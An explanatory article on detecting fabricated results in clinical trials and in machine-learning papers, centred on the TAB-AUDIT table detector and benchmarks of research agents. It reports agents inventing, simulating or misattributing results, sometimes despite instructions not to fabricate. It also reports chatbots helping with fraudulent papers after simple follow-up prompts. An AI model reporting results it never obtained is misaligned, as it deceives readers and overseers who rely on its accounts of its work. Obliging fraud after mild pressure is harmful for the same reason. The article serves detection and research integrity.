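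In the sequence described by Mo and colleagues, reviewers first look for retractions and missing registrations, then compare each paper with its protocol. They apply INSPECT-SR to the trials that raised concerns before extracting any results, and use statistical forensics last, for cases that are still in doubt. In a Cochrane review of ivermectin for COVID-19, a similar screen based largely on registration, ethics approval and the plausibility of authors and results excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials.

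That order suits reviewers, who may have hundreds of papers to assess. An editor should not copy it, because Carlisle's audit suggests that most false data stay hidden until someone examines the rows, even in trials that had raised no concerns. An editor can use the 21 checks to organise questions about registration and conduct, but should request the data at the start.

An editor can reject a trial without proving fraud. *INSPECT-SR* treats a trial as problematic if there are serious concerns about its data or findings, whether the cause is misconduct or an honest critical error. Unexplained flags in a data file are enough reason not to publish if the authors cannot produce the source records. The institution should determine whether somebody invented the patients, with or without a language model, because it can search its records and interview the staff.

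## Screening results tables in papers written by language models

An editor with doubts about a clinical trial can ask for the raw data and the hospital's records. A paper on machine learning has no patients, and its readers often have nothing to examine except the results tables, which usually give each system a row and each task a column. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, print a short one that GPT-4o invented:

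| Model | Coherence score | Token consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (ACR) | 0.72 | 1.2 million |
| Proposed framework | 0.83 | 0.9 million |

Four values are far too few for a digit test, and there are no randomised groups to compare. GRIM does not work on a coherence score, and it often cannot check accuracy scores either. With 500 test questions, an accuracy of 87.3% is impossible, but if the researchers averaged three runs, the divisor is 1,500 and every percentage with one decimal is possible. Many tables also omit the number of questions.

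Recalculation still works when a table prints totals or averages, though a newer model may get these right. Huang and colleagues also print a table by GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, that covers four systems and four language pairs and gives a correct average for each system.

### Chatbots asked to help with fraud

Chatbots that will write a paper with invented results are easy to find. Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the preprint server arXiv, tested 13 models with requests ranging from naive curiosity to deliberate fraud. They posted the results in January 2026 without peer review. According to Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (2026), GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. After simple follow-ups such as "can you tell me more", every model helped with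 at least some of the requests, if only by giving useful information. xAI's Grok-4 supplied a machine-learning paper with fake benchmark results.

Anthropic's Claude models resisted most, and Grok and early GPT models resisted least. However, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, designed and ran most of the test, and a language model judged the answers. Anthropic separately reported that Claude Opus 4.6 produced material usable for fraud about 1% of the time, compared with more than 30% for Grok-3.

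### Results that research agents never obtained

A model may also invent results when nobody has asked it to. A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and drafts a paper about the results. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on ten machine-learning projects. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Judging from the logs, failed code was probably the reason. When its code did not run, the agent often generated simulated results and carried on as if the experiment had worked, even when its instructions explicitly told it not to fabricate. Almost all of the ten papers by another agent, AI Scientist V2, also contained faked results.

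Human reviewers caught some of these inventions by reading the papers. One noticed that a paper reported a score of 0.65 for random guessing on a test where guessing should score about 0.5. The language models that Chen and colleagues used as judges could also inspect the code and logs, and found more inventions.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes papers that mention extra experiments nobody had run, even though the writing agent was told to leave out nonexistent results. The invented experiments often appeared in secondary analyses, where a reviewer is less likely to notice them than in the main results.

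Newer agents still have trouble reporting their work accurately. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents the same 15 open problems in physics, chemistry, computing and related fields. Of the 135 papers they wrote, 114 failed an integrity check that compared each paper with its code and logs. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed on every paper.

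A paper could fail for claiming 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, so the 114 failures are not a count of fabricated papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's public files to look up 211 reported results from a sample of 18 papers. It traced 158 to the right experiment. Another 47 were real values that had been misattributed. One paper reported an older method's accuracy as the new method's, and another reported a timing of 1.57 seconds as a multiplier of 1.57. Only six values were missing from the files, and some of those were quotations from earlier research or calculations that the agent had not saved. The sample overrepresented traceable numbers by design. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

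The number of failures also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, and it was also the agent with the best results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, twice as many as the original judge, but still ranked OpenAI's agents first.

A second agent can catch some invented results before publication. In the two projects described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times. A supervising agent, told to check their work, caught all five before the final draft.

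These benchmarks differ too much in their tasks and criteria to show a trend. But if misattribution is now the main problem, a test that uses only the table will miss much of it. A value from the wrong run still came from a real computation, so its digits are normal and it may fit well with the numbers around it.

### A detector for invented tables

Huang and colleagues designed TAB-AUDIT to detect wholly invented papers. They collected 1,012 human-written papers in natural language processing, all posted within the previous month, and had GPT-4o write 976 fabricated papers in the same field. For each one, GPT-4o received the abstracts of several related papers and a template with the usual sections and results tables, and it made up the results. Together, the two groups contained 5,284 tables. A separate test set had 197 papers by GPT-5.2 and 203 by human authors.

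The detector relies partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, it is about 2.8. Lower values mean more predictable text.

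TAB-AUDIT calculates this separately for two parts of each table. One is the headings, including the title and row labels, with every number masked. The other is the numbers alone, spelled out digit by digit. The model that does the predicting, called the observer, takes no part in writing the papers. The main version uses GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The feature that Huang and colleagues consider most important is the gap between the two perplexities:

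d = perplexity of digits − perplexity of headings

gap = sign(d) × ln(1 + |d|)

The logarithm keeps a few extreme tables from dominating. If the digits have a perplexity of 40 and the headings 15, d is 25 and the gap is ln 26, or about 3.3. If the perplexity is 10 for the digits and 60 for the headings, the gap is about −3.9.

A language model trained on thousands of tables can easily imitate their headings, but the numbers it invents don't come from an experiment. Its tables should therefore combine conventional headings with unusual digits. Huang and colleagues report that the gap between the two does tend to be larger in the fabricated papers.

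The detector also uses simple statistics that need no language model. The averages per table differ clearly between the two groups:

| Sign | Human papers | GPT-4o papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers equal to the table's most common value | 11% | 20% |
| Columns that rise or fall without interruption | 19% | 42% |
| Sortedness of columns | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Average number of decimal places | 1.6 | 1.0 |
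| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 50% | 24% |

The last row reflects that human authors often print an improvement beside the two scores it comes from, such as 71.2, 74.5 and 3.3. The number of decimal places also varied less among the GPT-4o tables. The groups overlap a great deal on all these signs, so none is much use for judging a single table. Every column in GPT-5.2's table of language pairs rises from top to bottom, which is one of the signs, but the same would happen in a real table that listed the systems from worst to best.

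Finally, TAB-AUDIT records layout features of each table, such as the number of rows and columns. It takes the median of every feature across a paper's tables and passes these medians to a classifier. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

### How many papers it catches

People find it difficult to tell fabricated tables from real ones. Three doctoral students in computer science tried it on 50 tables, half of them fabricated, and achieved an AUC of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. With so few tables, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.51 to 0.81, so the students may have done only slightly better than chance. They also saw each table on its own, while the detector could use all the tables in a paper.

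Huang and colleagues set the detector's threshold to flag about 5% of human papers, then tried it on papers it had not seen:

| Fabricated papers by | AUROC | Fabricated papers caught | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.883 | 21.8% | 5.4% |

Two detectors of machine-written prose, adapted to tables, did much worse on the GPT-4o papers, with AUCs of 0.683 and 0.397.

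The detector caught less than a quarter as many GPT-5.2 papers, yet its AUROC fell by only about a tenth. This is possible because the AUROC takes every threshold into account, while the share caught depends on just one. Suppose that the scores fall into three bands, and that the detector flags only papers in the highest:

| Score | Human papers | Fabricated papers |
|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 5% | 22% |
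| Middle | 13% | 73% |
| Low | 82% | 5% |

The AUROC is the probability that a random fabricated paper scores higher than a random human paper, counting ties as half. The percentages in this example are invented, though GPT-5.2's papers presumably had a similar pattern. A typical fabricated paper is in the middle band, where it scores higher than 82% of human papers and ties with another 13%. Over all the bands, the AUROC is 0.88, but only 22% of the fabricated papers score as high as the most suspicious human papers.

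An editor could catch more fabricated papers with a lower threshold. In the example, flagging the middle band too would catch 95% of the fabricated papers but flag 18% of the human ones. In a smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues, a version of the detector that used only perplexity caught 90% of GPT-5.2's papers and flagged 15% of the human ones.

Few journals could accept that many false alarms. Even at the stricter threshold, if GPT-5.2 had fabricated 2% of submissions, only about one in thirteen flagged papers would be fabricated.

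The threshold came from only 51 human papers, so the two or three with the highest scores determined where it fell. Its true false-positive rate could easily have been 2% or 10%. The rate turned out to be close to 5% on the test papers, but it was lower on a different collection. When Huang and colleagues ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of a leading conference in the field, it flagged 17, or 1.2%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would have flagged about 73 even if every paper was honest. Papers that have passed peer review may look less suspicious than new preprints. Huang and colleagues stress that a flag is not an allegation against any of the 17.

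### What the detector responds to

The results for separate groups of features cast doubt on the claim that the gap between digits and headings is the main clue. All of these figures come from logistic regression, a simpler classifier than the random forest, with GPT-2 as the observer:

| Features | AUROC | GPT-4o papers caught | Human papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.637 | 14% | 4% |
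| Perplexity of headings alone | 0.850 | 19% | 6% |
| Perplexity of digits alone | 0.890 | 26% | 4% |
| Digit and precision statistics | 0.950 | 70% | 5% |
| Layout alone | 0.963 | 85% | 5% |
| All features | 0.986 | 86% | 3% |

The gap is the weakest of the six. It did better with newer observers, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.794. Headings alone did better than the gap with every observer, which counts against the argument that models imitate headings well but fail on the numbers. Layout alone caught almost as many model-written papers as all the features together, but the full set flagged fewer human-written papers.

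A table's layout is weak evidence of whether anyone ran an experiment. GPT-4o's tables may have been recognisable because they were small, and small size could also produce several of the numeric signs unless the software corrects for it. In GPT-4o's table of four numbers, the most common value makes up at least a quarter of the entries. Each column has two different values, so it can only rise or fall, and no row has the three numbers needed for one to be the difference between the other two. A genuine table of the same size would have the same features.

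The detector may also partly have learned to separate tables that compare systems from other kinds of table. GPT-4o's template specified results tables, while the human table that Huang and colleagues print as an example lists the size of a collection of texts.

With logistic regression, the perplexity features alone caught 17% of the GPT-5.2 papers (AUROC 0.855, false-positive rate 6.5%), while all the features together caught only 6% (AUROC 0.825, false-positive rate 3.9%). The difference in false-positive rates explains some of the difference in papers caught. Layout and the numeric statistics therefore seem to have helped mainly with papers by GPT-4o. Perplexity carried over better to a new model, though not well enough to make a useful screen.

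A more basic problem is that every fabricated paper in the study came from a machine and every genuine one had human authors. A detector could separate the two groups by recognising machine writing, without any information about whether the results were real. Testing it on genuine experiments written up by a model would help to show whether it detects fabrication or machine writing, because the numbers in those papers come from measurements but a model chooses the headings, the layout and the number of decimals. The detector relies so much on layout that it seems quite likely to flag many of these papers, which would cast suspicion on honest researchers who had used a model to write.

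Some of the human papers probably had help from a model, since researchers now widely use models for writing, but these papers can't serve as a control unless we know which ones they are. The 21 agent-written papers that passed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* could serve as a first control, but they cover other sciences, so the test would also need human papers from those fields. The study also lacks tables invented by people, which would show whether the detector responds to invention when no machine is involved.

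Huang and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their software may misread complicated tables, particularly ones with merged cells, and the results depend on the choice of observer. The detector has no access to code, logs or raw results. Taking the median across tables also hides a single invented table in an otherwise genuine paper. This is a serious weakness when screening papers by research agents, because their invented results often appear in a secondary analysis. Huang and colleagues recommend using the detector only to decide which papers to examine by hand.

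### Tracing a number to its run

When a research agent writes a paper, its result files allow checks that are impossible from the paper's table alone. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote takes each number in the paper and searches the files for a value that rounds to it. Large files contain so many numbers that this search alone accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in two samples, so the checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label of the value in the file. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them.

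Of the 211 results in the sample, the checker certified 85, and human annotators agreed with 78 of those. An estimated 57% to 72% of the uncertified numbers, depending on the sample, were also traceable. The checker often missed these because a sentence contained several results or a label was too general. A failure to certify a number is therefore a reason to check it by hand, but not evidence that it was invented.

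The checker ran successfully on 99 of the benchmark's papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. The averages for the other seven agents were between 8% and 17%. Certification confirms only that a number agrees with the files, so all the results of a badly designed experiment can still be certified.

Readers of an ordinary paper rarely have these files. A conference could ask for them with every submission, as the journal *Anaesthesia* did with spreadsheets of patient data.
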